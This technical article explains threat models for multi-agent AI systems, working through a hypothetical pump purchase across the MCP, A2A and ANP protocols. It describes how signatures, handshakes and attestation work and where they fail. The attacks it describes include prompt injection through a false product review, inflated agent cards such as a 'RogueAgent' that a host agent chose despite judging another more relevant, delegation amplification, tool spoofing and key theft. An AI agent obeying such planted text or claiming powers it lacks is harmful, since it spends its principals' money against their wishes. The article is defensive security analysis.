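# Threat models for multi-agent systems: compromised agents, rogue operators, translation gateways, trust-score manipulation and downgrade attacks

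## The parts of a multi-agent system and the checks between them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages and hand work to one another. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to choose its actions and carries them out through software tools and messages, often without a person approving each step. Many such systems run inside one company under the control of a single team, but no single team controls the whole system when agents of different companies deal with each other directly. A company that lets its agent deal with outside agents therefore needs a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack the system, which check should stop each attacker, and what must be true for that check to work.

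### The parts, shown on an order for pumps

A hypothetical purchase shows how the parts work together. Company A's buying agent orders 200 pumps from the sales agent of company B, which makes them. At 40 euros each, the pumps come to 8,000 euros, and company A lets its agent spend at most 10,000 euros on one order. The companies have never traded before.

Companies A and B are operators, which means they run the agents and hold the secret keys the agents use to prove who they are. An operator can change its agent's model, instructions or tools at any time, and the other company cannot see the change directly.

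An agent is also harder to identify than a computer or a user account. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Communication Networks* that one agent may run across several devices, act for different people or organisations, and pass parts of its task to other agents. The receiver of a message therefore needs to know more than the network address it came from, including which agent is acting, for whom and under what authority. Company B has to check that the message comes from company A's buying agent, and that this agent may commit company A to spending 8,000 euros.

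A third company runs the registry, a service that records which agents exist. For each agent, the registry stores a public key (the openly shared counterpart of its secret key), a list of permissions and a trust score, a number that sums up the agent's past conduct. The buying agent looks up pump suppliers there and deals only with those whose score is high enough.

A fourth company runs the gateway. Company A's agent sends orders in the format of one protocol, A2A, while company B takes orders in the format of another, MCP, so the gateway translates each message. (Engineers also use "gateway" for a component that only routes and filters traffic.) Translation is in demand because there are many rival protocols. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists half a dozen besides MCP and A2A, including a discovery standard by authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face that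 appeared in summer 2026. Some protocols have merged, such as IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which became part of A2A in August 2025, according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

### What MCP, A2A and ANP are for

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools. The application that contains the agent runs a client, which sends requests to an MCP server. The server offers tools, such as a database search or an order form, and runs them on request. The current version, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date. Every request is now self-contained and carries the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities. The tool's name also appears in a header, a labelled line ahead of the message body, so a gateway can route a call without reading the body. Developers download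 MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) note in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that MCP has no mandatory check tying a tool to its provider, so a client connected to several servers can run the wrong provider's tool. If two pump makers both offer a tool named "create order", an order like this one can go to the wrong maker.

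The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. An exchange starts with an agent card, a file that lists an agent's name, skills, web addresses, supported protocol versions and the ways a client may log in. The client can fetch the card from a standard address on the operator's website, get it from a private registry, or have it configured by hand (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). The specification defines no standard interface for registries, and in practice each registry's operator decides what an entry contains and who may change it.

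Once the buying agent has company B's card, it logs in and sends a message. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task. A task is a piece of work with its own identifier, and it moves through fixed states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". A sales agent might pause the task to ask for a delivery address, then complete it and return an order confirmation. The client sees only what the remote agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. Advertising companies are already building such agents. Rijo describes seller agents that use their cards to offer to answer deal proposals, and buyer agents that read the cards and open tasks.

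Company B could offer its sales desk as an MCP tool or as an A2A agent. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, distinguish the two by who interprets the data. They explain that an MCP server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret, whereas a remote agent decides for itself which data to consult and how to interpret them. The gateway in the pump order has to translate between the two protocols. An A2A message can hold free text, files and structured data, while the MCP tool takes named arguments, so software in the gateway has to turn "200 pumps at 40 euros" into a quantity, a unit price and a currency.

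The Eon engineers also found that A2A has no standard field for the identity of the person making a request. They put the user's identity into a field meant for grouping related messages, which worked because Eon controlled both ends. Company B has no such arrangement with company A, so it can learn that the buying agent sent the order, but it has no standard field to check for which employee wanted the pumps.

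A2A reached its first stable version, 1.0, in March 2026. By November the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate. Since August the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted A2A alongside MCP. The foundation counts more than 150 organisations as backers of A2A, but Rijo found only 5 of 22 AI firms using it. Eon still ran version 0.3 in August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains in its migration advice that the official software kits include a mode for communicating with 0.3 systems.

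The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is meant for a more open setting, in which any two agents on the internet can identify each other without a central authority. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the protocol into three layers. The lowest layer handles identity and encryption. In the middle layer, agents negotiate in ordinary language which format to use, and can then generate and test the code for it. The top layer covers descriptions of agents and ways to find them.

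ANP identifies agents with decentralised identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. Each identifier points to a document that contains the agent's public key. The agent includes its identifier and a signature in its first request. The server checks the signature against the public key, then returns a token that the agent can use for later requests.

ANP is the least settled of the three protocols. A W3C community group is working on a draft, and Chang (2026) reported that at its 29 July meeting the group was still discussing which identifier methods ANP should support. W3C notes on its *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* page that hosting the group does not imply endorsement. Anbiaee and colleagues found no rigorous security assessment of ANP in the literature.

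### What a hash, a signature, a certificate and a policy rule prove

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns an order of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same order always gives the same hash, and changing the price from 40 to 41 euros gives a completely different one. Researchers have published no practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If company B receives the order by one route and its hash by another, it can hash the order itself and compare the two results. A match proves that the order is the one somebody used to make the hash.

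A hash does not prove who made it. An attacker who changes 200 pumps to 2,000 can hash the altered order and send the new hash with it, so a hash is only as trustworthy as the route by which it arrived. A hash also does not keep the order secret, because a rival who knows the layout can hash the order with every plausible price and see which result matches. And because a hash depends on the exact characters rather than their meaning, the same order has two different hashes if one program writes the price before the quantity and another writes it after.

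A signature links an order to a person or organisation. Company A creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one. To sign an order *m*, the software of company A's agent computes the hash *H(m)* and combines it with the private key to make a signature *s*. Company B feeds *m*, *s* and the public key into a verification procedure, which returns yes or no. A yes proves that someone with company A's private key signed exactly this order.

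The signer might be a thief with a copy of the key, or the real buying agent acting on instructions that an attacker slipped into text it read, since the software signs whatever the agent produces. Attestation, which is signed evidence of the model, tools and instructions an agent is running, addresses part of this problem. A signature also doesn't show whether an order is new. If an attacker records the signed order and sends it again a week later, the signature is still valid, so each order needs a unique number and company B has to keep a record of the numbers it has already accepted.

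Agent cards need signatures for the same reason orders do. *Card Signing*, from the agent-building framework AG2, explains that a client fetches the card before any trust exists between the two sides. Anyone who can alter the card can send the client to another host or remove a login requirement. Version 1.0 of A2A supports signed cards, but a signature protects the client only if it is checked, and AG2 makes both signing and checking optional.

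Company B needs company A's public key to check A's signatures, but a public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. Company B checks the issuer's signature with the issuer's public key, which it already has. In the pump order, the registry serves much the same purpose, because both companies get each other's keys from it.

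A certificate proves that the issuer vouched for the link between name and key. The strength of that assurance depends on what the issuer checked, which for an ordinary website certificate is often only control of the web address. Company B cannot tell from such a certificate whether company A pays its bills. If company A replaces the model behind the agent, or a thief copies the private key, the certificate stays valid until it expires or the issuer revokes it (declares it invalid early). Revocation helps only if company B checks for it. ANP's identifiers can work without an issuer, but when the document containing the public key is on an ordinary web server, whoever controls the server can replace the key.

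The fourth check is a policy rule, a written condition on the action itself that ordinary code tests, outside the language model, before the action goes ahead. Company A's rule allows an order if quantity times unit price is at most 10,000 euros. The order for 200 pumps at 40 euros each comes to 8,000 euros and passes. An order for 300 at the same price comes to 12,000 euros and fails, however persuasive the text that led the agent to request it, because the code checks only the total.

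A pass proves that the numbers the checker received satisfied the rule, but the pumps may still be overpriced. At 50 euros each, the order costs exactly 10,000 euros and passes, although company A pays 2,000 euros too much. Two separate orders of 8,000 euros also pass, unless the rule applies to a running total. If company A applies the rule before the order leaves its own systems, the check cannot catch a change that the gateway makes afterwards.

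The companies that use the protocols have to write such rules themselves. Kevin Paige, the security chief of C1.ai, says in CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026) that MCP and A2A supply a dial tone but don't settle who has the right to make the call. Lin (2026) makes the same point about agent cards in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, where presenting a card does not mean an agent has been approved for entry. Even after Company B verifies every signature, it still has to decide whether to sell.

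### Where the five attackers stand

An attacker who compromises company A's buying agent, perhaps through instructions hidden in a supplier's catalogue, can place orders that carry company A's genuine signature. A rogue operator already has access. Whoever runs the buying agent can raise its limit to 100,000 euros, and whoever runs the registry can store a false key under company B's name. The translation gateway between the two companies can change 200 pumps to 2,000 when it rewrites the A2A message as an MCP call. An attacker can also manipulate the registry's trust scores from outside. For example, a bad pump maker can raise its own score through sham sales between agents it controls and win the order instead of company B. In a downgrade attack, someone on the connection makes the newest protocol version appear unavailable, so the two agents fall back on an older version with weaker checks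 even though both support the newest one.

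## Listing the attackers and stating what is assumed

Company A can write its threat model as a table with one row per attacker. Each row states what is worth protecting, where control passes from one party to another, who the attacker is, which check should stop them, what that check assumes, and what risk remains.

### The six parts of a row

Company A starts by listing what it wants to protect. In the pump order, that includes its money, the correct quantity and price, the secrecy of the deal, and the ability to order pumps when it needs them. An attack may harm only one of these. For example, a rival who reads the order learns the price but doesn't change what company A pays.

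The next step is to mark every point where control passes from one party or agent to another, which security engineers call a trust boundary. The order crosses one when it leaves company A's systems, another when it enters the gateway and a third when it reaches company B. Incoming text also crosses boundaries, for instance when the buying agent reads a supplier's catalogue. Boundaries also exist between agents inside one company. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, in which each agent has a role, a set of tools and a list of the other agents that may send it messages. An engineer can use these lists to check whether the agent that fetches outside documents can send messages directly to the agent that runs code.

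An attack often enters a system in one place and does its harm in another. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, point out that hostile text from a tool can distort an agent's reasoning, stay in its memory and cause an unauthorised action later. Each row therefore records the boundary the attack crosses separately from the asset to be protected.

The row should state the attacker's position and powers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers by their position, how much they know about the system, what they want, and whether they attack once or over many sessions. A pump maker that hides instructions in its catalogue is an outsider that sees only how the agent responds. Someone who has tampered with the software that company A built its agent from has a much stronger position.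 The row should also state what the attacker cannot do, because a check that stops one attacker may be useless against a stronger one.

An assumption is something that must be true for the check to work but that the check does not test. The remaining risk is what the attacker can still do when the check works and all its assumptions hold. The row below, printed vertically to fit the page, covers an attacker on the connection between company A and the gateway.

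| Part | Entry for the pump order |
|---|---|
| Worth protecting | The quantity and price: 200 pumps at 40 euros each |
| Where control changes hands | The connection between company A's buying agent and the gateway |
| Attacker | Someone who controls the connection and can read, change, hold back and resend messages, but does not have company A's private key |
| Check | The gateway verifies company A's signature and rejects any order number it has accepted before |
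| Assumptions | Only company A's agent can use the private key; the registry gave the gateway the right public key; the gateway keeps a complete record of order numbers; the agent signed what company A wanted |
| Remaining risk | The attacker can delay or block the order, and can read it if company A did not encrypt it |

Each assumption that somebody could break needs its own row. For example, if the registry's operator gives the gateway a false public key, the operator can sign an altered order with the matching private key and the gateway will accept it. The new row lists the registry's operator as the attacker. Company A can stop adding rows once, for each assumption, it has another check in place or has recorded that it accepts the risk.

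If company B's price of 40 euros ends on Friday, an attacker could still make company A pay more by holding the order back until Monday, even though the check worked.

### The network attacker and what agents add

The attacker in this row is the Dolev-Yao attacker, a standard figure in cryptography named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who published the idea in 1983. Every message passes through this attacker, who can read, change, drop or resend it, or make up a new one. The attacker cannot break the cryptography, so they can't decrypt a message or forge a signature without the right key. The model deliberately assumes a powerful attacker, because if a protocol is secure against someone who controls the whole network, its designers don't have to guess which cable or router a real attacker might reach.

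The model fits agents less well because it deals with messages in transit between participants who follow the protocol exactly, whereas an agent also interprets what it reads. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) considers an attacker with no control over the network. The agent, its tools and the websites it visits work as designed, and the attacker can only supply content that the agent later reads, such as a review or an email.

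Suppose a false review of company B's pumps advises buyers to order at least 250, because smaller orders take months to arrive. The review reaches the buying agent encrypted and unaltered, from a genuine website. The agent then signs an order for 250 pumps, which costs exactly 10,000 euros and is within the agent's limit. The order also passes the gateway's signature check, although company A wanted 200 pumps. The attack breaks the assumption that the agent signed what company A wanted, and the attacker needs far less power than a Dolev-Yao attacker has.

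*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) therefore adds three powers to the Dolev-Yao attacker. The first is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. The second is capability inflation, in which an agent claims abilities or permissions it does not have. For example, a delivery company's agent might claim in its card to handle payments, so that other agents send it payment details. The third is delegation amplification, in which an agent passes on rights it was never given. For example, the buying agent might give a helper agent the right to ask for quotes, and the helper might then give a third agent the right to place orders.

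Zheng and Zhang give the rule *D(A, B) ⊆ C(A)*, which means that the permissions *D* that agent A passes to agent B must all be among the permissions *C* that A originally held. They found nothing in the A2A specification that enforces it.

Zheng and Zhang wrote 11 security rules of this kind and tested them on small models of five agent protocols, including MCP, A2A and ANP. A program checked every state that each model could reach and found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations of protocol and rule. They then joined protocols through a shared bridge, much like the gateway in the pump order, and tested 21 rules for the combined systems. The systems broke 20 of them, and analyzing one protocol at a time would not have revealed any of those failures.

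A violation in such a model means that the specification does not rule out the attack, though a particular gateway may still have its own checks against it. The models also contained only two or three agents, so a rule that held there could fail in a larger system. Company A's gateway needs its own rows, even if somebody has already analysed MCP and A2A separately.

### STRIDE and MAESTRO as checklists

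Engineers use checklists to find rows they have missed. STRIDE, which came out of Microsoft in the 1990s, takes its name from the initials of six kinds of harm:

- **Spoofing:** a stranger poses as company A.
- **Tampering:** somebody changes the price on the way.
- **Repudiation:** company A denies having placed the order.
- **Information disclosure:** a rival learns what company A pays.
- **Denial of service:** somebody floods company B's sales agent with requests until it stops responding.
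- **Elevation of privilege:** the buying agent gains the power to approve orders above its limit.

At each boundary, the engineer asks whether each of the six could happen.

STRIDE helps an engineer think of what could go wrong. MAESTRO, a newer checklist for AI agents, builds on it by dividing the system into seven layers in which to look for those problems: the AI models, the data, the agent software and protocols, the computers and networks they run on, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider group of agents that interact.

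*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) lists a weakness, a route of attack, a risk level and remedies for each threat. Huang and Habler rate agent impersonation as a high risk and downgrade attacks as a medium one, because they consider downgrade attacks unlikely but potentially serious. The ratings are their own judgement from April 2025, when A2A was new.

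Their entries have no field for a remedy's assumptions. One of their remedies for impersonation is a trusted registry that confirms which agents are genuine. This works only if the registry's operator is honest and nobody has broken into the registry. An engineer who copied the remedy without adding these assumptions would overlook the threat of a rogue registry operator.

### Twelve risks, six causes and 193 threats

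Published lists of threats differ greatly in length and purpose. Anbiaee and colleagues compare MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, a protocol in which agents agree on a way of communicating by exchanging documents that describe it. They identify twelve risks, four for each stage in the life of a system:

- **Set-up:** weak identity checks, unprotected registration files, clashing names and the lack of a basic security policy.
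- **Operation:** tools with no firm link to their provider, leaks of data, excessive permissions and missing limits on the number of requests.
- **Updates:** old credentials that still work, no protection against a return to older versions, unverified updates and uncontrolled changes in the software that a system depends on.

The scoring method follows a guide from the US standards agency NIST. Each risk gets a likelihood *L* and an impact *I* from 1 to 3, and its score is *R = L × I*. A score of 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. For example, a weakness that is easy to exploit (3) and does moderate damage (2) scores 6, which is high. MCP and Agora did worst overall, and A2A was mostly in the middle. ANP did best at set-up because its identifiers let agents prove who they are cryptographically.

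The scores come from reading specifications, since there were few public deployments and little incident data. They also go out of date quickly. For example, the comparison treats A2A's agent cards as unsigned, but version 1.0 supports signatures. Other researchers may also judge the same protocol differently. Zheng and Zhang, who describe ANP as a negotiation protocol, considered its specification the least mature of those they studied. A protocol can have a good identity design and a vague specification, so company A can learn little about a particular row from a single rating for the whole protocol.

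Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, trace each of six threats to something missing from the design of current systems.

| Threat | What is missing |
|---|---|
| An agent lies about who built it or what it can do | A firm link between the agent and its developer, code and operator |
| A helper agent uses more permissions than it received | A rule that permissions can only shrink as agents pass them on |
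| Long chains of delegation hide where authority came from | A limit on the length of the chain, and revocation that reaches every agent in it |
| Agents of different companies cannot verify each other | A source of trust that both companies share |
| An agent runs up costs that nobody can trace to it | Usage records tied to the agent rather than to an access key |
| An agent denies having done something | Signed logs that nobody can quietly change |

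InterSAGE, a design by Zou and colleagues, gives each agent an identity card that ties it to its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs. The card also sets the most the agent may ever do, and the registry signs it. A developer might allow a buying agent to read catalogues, place orders and make payments. Company A might then remove the right to make payments, and a helper agent might receive only the right to read catalogues. Signatures fix these limits, so a badly written policy cannot restore a right that somebody removed earlier. InterSAGE is still only a design, and they leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later work.

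*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) has the longest list, with 193 main threats in nine categories: the link between agents and tools, data leakage, injection, identity, memory poisoning, non-determinism (the same input leading to different behaviour), misplaced trust, timing and monitoring, and workflow design.

To compile the list of threats, the team first wrote an 86-chapter description of how agent systems work. They then had a generative AI model propose threats based on the description and explain why each differed from threats to a single AI model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the first review, and the team then corrected or removed some candidates. They were still searching the literature for evidence on each threat when they published.

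Nguyen and colleagues also scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover the list, using a three-point scale and expecting an average of at least 2. The average across all frameworks was only 1.231 for non-determinism and 1.340 for data leakage. Guidance from the Agentic Security Initiative, run by the security non-profit OWASP, ranked highest with 65.3 per cent coverage. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any category, which seems to contradict that figure. The 65.3 per cent may represent an average score of 1.96 out of 3, which would be just below their minimum.

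AI can produce candidate attacks with little effort, but people still have to remove duplicates and judge whether each attack could really happen. Two entries on the list describe almost the same problem, in which a user accepts a suggestion without seeing which tools run behind it. Another describes a speed-up technique for graphics chips that removes the check on a tool's inputs, although such checks normally run in separate software.

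The starting material also shapes the list. The 86 chapters include a part on NVIDIA's agent software, and many of the threats involve NVIDIA chips and the tools for monitoring them. Those threats matter little to a company that wants to buy pumps. The starting material also partly explains the low scores. One of the 16 frameworks is a 2021 guide for auditing AI in US federal agencies, which was not meant to cover technical details of this kind.

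A long list also gives little information about which attacks researchers have tried. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that ran attacks on agents and published code, data or other materials, and found that most of the evidence came from single agents. Company A can use the list of 193 threats to look for rows it has missed, but can't judge from the list's length how likely any of them are.

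### How an exclusion can make a system look safe

Every threat model leaves something out, and what it omits affects how safe a system appears. Two more designs show this. *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) combines signed identities and encryption with cryptographic proofs that an agent's action obeys a policy. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes that several AI validators examine a change to a computer system before a gate lets it through. The table compares both with four of the models above.

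| Published model | What the attacker can do | What it takes as safe or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* | Write text that an agent later reads | The agent, its tools and the services it uses |
| Anbiaee and colleagues, test of MCP | Run an MCP server that the client can find | Other computers, the network and the cryptography |
| Zheng and Zhang | Control the network, inject instructions, inflate claims and widen delegated permissions | Physical access, and secrets that leak through timing or other side effects |
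| Zou and colleagues | Control the network and the agent's own program | The registry, the software that guards the keys, and misuse of permissions the agent really has |
| Adapala and Alugubelly | Control the network, take over agents, and manipulate their memory and tools | Collusion between agents, for which the protocol has no remedy |
| *Semantic Quorum Assurance* | Take over the agent that proposes a change, mislead the validators and supply false evidence | The computer that runs the gate, and all keys |

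A demonstration of an attack is stronger when it assumes a weak attacker. In the MCP test, Anbiaee and colleagues set up a fake server whose payment tool had the same name as the real one. When the client took the first matching tool and the fake was listed first, it called the fake in all 100 trials. When the two tools had identical descriptions and the client chose at random, it called the fake in 52 of 100. The test shows that an attacker needs only a server that the client can find. It does not show how often the problem occurs in practice, because the results follow almost directly from how the client chose.

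A defence is more likely to get good results when it is tested against a weak attacker. Adapala and Alugubelly simulated up to 1,000 agents and report that none of 20,000 attacks succeeded, half of them attempts to impersonate an agent and half attempts to break a policy. The attackers did not adapt to the defence, and the simulation used estimated timings instead of running the real cryptographic software. The result therefore mostly restates the assumption that nobody can forge a signature or a proof.

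None of the 20,000 attacks involved collusion. Two pump makers with genuine identities could agree to quote 48 euros per pump instead of 40. Company A would then overpay by 1,600 euros for 200 pumps, and every signature and policy check would pass.

A hostile host, meaning a computer that an attacker controls, can make the checks that run on it worthless. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, whoever controls the computer that runs the gate can let a dangerous change through even if every validator rejects it. Likewise, an intruder who takes over the server that applies Company A's spending limit can raise the limit or skip the check.

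A stolen key is harder to notice, because everything the thief signs looks genuine. With the registry's main key, a thief could issue valid InterSAGE identity cards to agents that do not exist, and every company that checked the cards would accept them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave protecting the key to other measures, such as special hardware.

Adapala and Alugubelly are less consistent. They list a stolen key as a remaining risk under spoofing, but under repudiation they assume no remaining risk, because signatures are binding. But if a thief signs an order with company A's key, company A can truthfully deny having placed it, and company B cannot tell from the signature whether that is true.

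A closed list of attacks can have the same effect as a generous assumption. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) reports that its defence detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms, and calls those categories exhaustive. They cover only manipulation of prompts and context, so they exclude colluding suppliers and a dishonest registry operator. Company A can avoid this by adding a row for each attacker it would otherwise leave out, with "none" in the check column.

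## Compromised agents: signature checks and attestation

When company B receives an order in the name of company A's buying agent, the order may be false for four reasons. An impostor may have sent it, claiming to be the buying agent without having its private key. A key thief may have sent it, having copied the private key, and can sign orders on any computer. The buying agent may be an altered agent, which still runs at company A with the right key, but somebody has swapped its model, one of its tools or its system prompt (its operator's standing instructions). Or it may be a steered agent, which is exactly the program that company A installed but follows instructions that an attacker hid in something it read.

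Company A needs a separate row in its threat model for each of these, because a signature check catches only the impostor.

### A signed handshake, step by step

A signature on an order shows that somebody used the private key at some point. In a handshake, the buying agent must prove that it can use the key now. Microsoft describes such a handshake for AgentMesh, the part of its Agent Governance Toolkit that handles identity and trust between agents. The toolkit is free and open-source, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. The *AgentMesh* package is a public preview, so its programming interfaces may still change.

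In the procedure from Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), company B creates a challenge, which consists of an identifier and 32 random bytes, and sends it to the buying agent. The buying agent adds a random value of its own and its registered name, signs the combined text and sends back the result. The signed text has four parts:

*challenge identifier : B's random value : the agent's random value : the agent's name*

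Company B then makes eight checks in a fixed order and rejects the agent at the first failure.

| Check | Whom it stops |
|---|---|
| The answer names the challenge that company B sent | An impostor who resends the answer to an earlier challenge |
| The challenge is no more than 30 seconds old | An impostor who has held back a genuine answer for later |
| The agent's name is the one company B expected | Another registered agent that answers in its place |
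| The registry lists the agent as active | An unregistered impostor, and anyone using an identity that the registry has revoked |
| The signature is valid under the registered public key | An impostor without the private key |
| The public key in the answer is the registered one | An impostor who sends a public key of their own |
| The trust score in the registry is high enough | An agent with a poor record |
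| The registry lists the permissions that the task needs | An agent that claims permissions it does not have |

The random value protects against replay, the resending of a recorded message. Signed orders required a record of every accepted number, but here company B picks the value itself and only has to remember the challenges that are still open. Since 32 random bytes can take 2²⁵⁶ values, company B will in practice never send the same challenge twice, so an old answer won't match a new challenge. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a companion specification, also has company B delete each challenge after one use, whether the check succeeded or failed.

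The 30-second limit lets company B clear out unanswered challenges. The company keeps at most 1,000 open at a time and refuses to create more. This protects its memory, but an attacker who triggers enough challenges and answers none can keep genuine agents waiting.

The comparison with the registered key matters because anyone can create a key pair. An impostor could sign the challenge with a new private key and send the matching public key, and the signature would pass a check against that key. Company B therefore verifies the signature with the key from the registry. For the same reason, it ignores the trust score and permissions that the agent reports about itself, which are not part of the signed text, and looks them up in the registry. These checks assume that the registry's entries are true.

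The signed text also leaves out the name of the company that issued the challenge, which makes a relay attack possible. An impostor could tell company B that it is the buying agent, receive a challenge, and get the real buying agent to answer it, for example by opening a handshake with that agent at the same moment. The impostor could then give company B a fresh answer with a genuine signature. Company B can prevent this by tying the handshake to the connection, and Microsoft recommends running the handshake over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection on which both sides present certificates. The specification says that implementations "should" support this, so a system without it can still conform.

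The handshake does not protect the order that follows it, so the order still needs a secure connection or a signature of its own.

### Stolen keys and revocation

The key thief passes every check in the table because the registry lists the buying agent as active and the thief's signature matches the registered key. To stop the thief, Company A has to notice the theft and have the registry mark the identity as revoked, which makes the fourth check fail.

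Even then, company B may keep accepting the thief for a while. The handshake takes 10 to 50 milliseconds on first contact, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. To save that time, company B's software reuses a successful result for 15 minutes by default, and it looks for a stored result before it consults the registry. If company B accepted the thief at 10:00 and company A revokes the identity at 10:01, the thief can pass as the buying agent until 10:15. Company B can avoid this for large orders by requiring a fresh handshake each time. For agent cards, Microsoft chose the safer order and always checks for revocation before using a stored result.

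Replacing keys regularly limits how long a thief can use a stolen key unnoticed. AgentMesh does this every 24 hours by default. The agent creates a new pair of keys and uses the old private key to sign a statement naming both public keys, which shows that the new key belongs to the same agent. The stolen key then no longer matches the registry. But a thief who acts first can sign a valid statement naming a key of their own, and company A may be locked out of its own agent's identity. Company A therefore needs a second way to prove its identity to the registry's operator. AgentMesh requires every agent to have a human sponsor with an email address, which could serve as a starting point.

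The agent, or the thief acting in its name, may also have passed on permissions before company A noticed the theft. Microsoft specifies a command that cancels every permission a compromised agent has given to others.

### What a signed agent card proves

Company A's agent faces the same question when it fetches company B's agent card. In A2A 1.0, the signer first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that both sides compute the same hash even if their software orders the fields differently. The signature comes with the key's name and can include a web address where the client can fetch the key, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

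If the client simply follows that address, the check doesn't show that the card came from company B. An attacker can write a card in company B's name, sign it with a new key and link to that key. The client then fetches the key and finds the signature valid. This proves only that whoever signed the card has the matching private key and that nobody has changed the card since.

Microsoft warns about the same problem with AgentMesh cards, which contain the signer's public key. The specification ranks three ways to verify such a card. The client should use an identity it already knows, if it has one. Otherwise, it should take the key from the registry, and verification fails if the registry does not list the agent. A client with no registry can fall back on the key inside the card, which is known as trust on first use. If the client remembers the key, it will notice when a later card has a different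 one, but it has no protection at the first meeting, so this method would not protect companies A and B the first time they trade.

Company A therefore has to decide in advance whose signatures it accepts. Lin lists the decisions that the A2A specification leaves to each operator, including how to obtain the keys and what to do when a signer revokes a key or a card.

Even a card that company B really signed contains only company B's claims about itself. In an experiment described in LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a security consultant set up four dummy agents, including a currency converter and a "RogueAgent" whose card claimed that it could do everything well and told readers to always pick it. A host agent, which chooses who gets each task, then received a question about the value of one pound in dollars. In its written reasoning, it identified the currency converter as the directly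 relevant agent, but it chose RogueAgent anyway. A signature would not have helped, since RogueAgent's operator would have signed the card. The experiment put one question to one model, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work.

### Attestation and who does the measuring

An attacker can alter an agent, for example by adding "always choose the most expensive supplier" to its system prompt, and the agent will still pass the handshake because its key has not changed. To detect the change, company B needs attestation, which shows what the agent holding the key is running.

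Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, describe one way to provide it. Company A's certificate authority, the service that issues its agents' certificates, writes the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the approved system prompt into the buying agent's identity token, then signs the token. With every request, the agent also sends a signed report of the model, tools and prompt it is running. Company B compares the report with the token and refuses the request if they differ. Because the token contains only a hash of the prompt, company B does not have to see company A's instructions. Company A has to issue a new token whenever it changes the prompt, even slightly.

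This comparison stopped every swapped model, replaced tool and edited prompt in Nguyen and Husain's simulation. But the simulation ran all the companies in a single process, used plain comparisons instead of signed reports, and checked the agent that received a request, not the one that sent it. It also identified a tool by the names of its software module and function, so an attacker who changed a tool's code but kept the names would probably have passed the check. The result shows that software can spot a mismatch when it has truthful measurements.

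In ATI, the host, the computer that runs the calling agent, reports the measurements, so an attacker who controls the host can falsify them. Suppose an attacker takes over company A's server and rewrites the system prompt. The attacker can leave the old prompt's hash in the report and have the server sign it as usual. Company B then receives a correctly signed report that matches the token, while the agent follows the new prompt. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI cannot detect false reports from a compromised host. ATI can detect changes made by someone who can edit the agent's settings but not the software that reports on them.

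Hardware can close this gap. Some processors and security chips can measure software, which means computing a hash of it before it runs. The chip signs a report containing the hash with a private key that never leaves the hardware, and company B checks the signature with a public key that the chip's maker vouches for. To make sure the report is new, company B can send a random value for the chip to include, as in the handshake. The attacker on company A's server can still rewrite the prompt, but the chip will report a different hash if the measurement covers the prompt.

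That protection assumes that nobody has broken the chip or stolen the maker's signing key. The measurement must also cover everything that matters. Many agents send their text to a model in another company's data centre. A chip in company A's server can then confirm which model the software requested, but not which one answered. Proof of which model answered would have to come from hardware in that data centre. Nguyen and Husain leave hardware measurement to later engineering.

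Little of this is available to companies yet. AgentMesh has a record type that lets one party vouch for the integrity of another's software, but these records are still unsigned, and Microsoft says to treat them as information, not proof. Nguyen and Husain looked through several open-source toolkits in October 2026, including Microsoft's, and found none that lets one company check the model and tools of another company's agent.

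Attestation also checks only whether the agent matches what company A approved. If company A approves a prompt that tells the agent to cheat its suppliers, the report still matches.

### Why a steered agent passes every check

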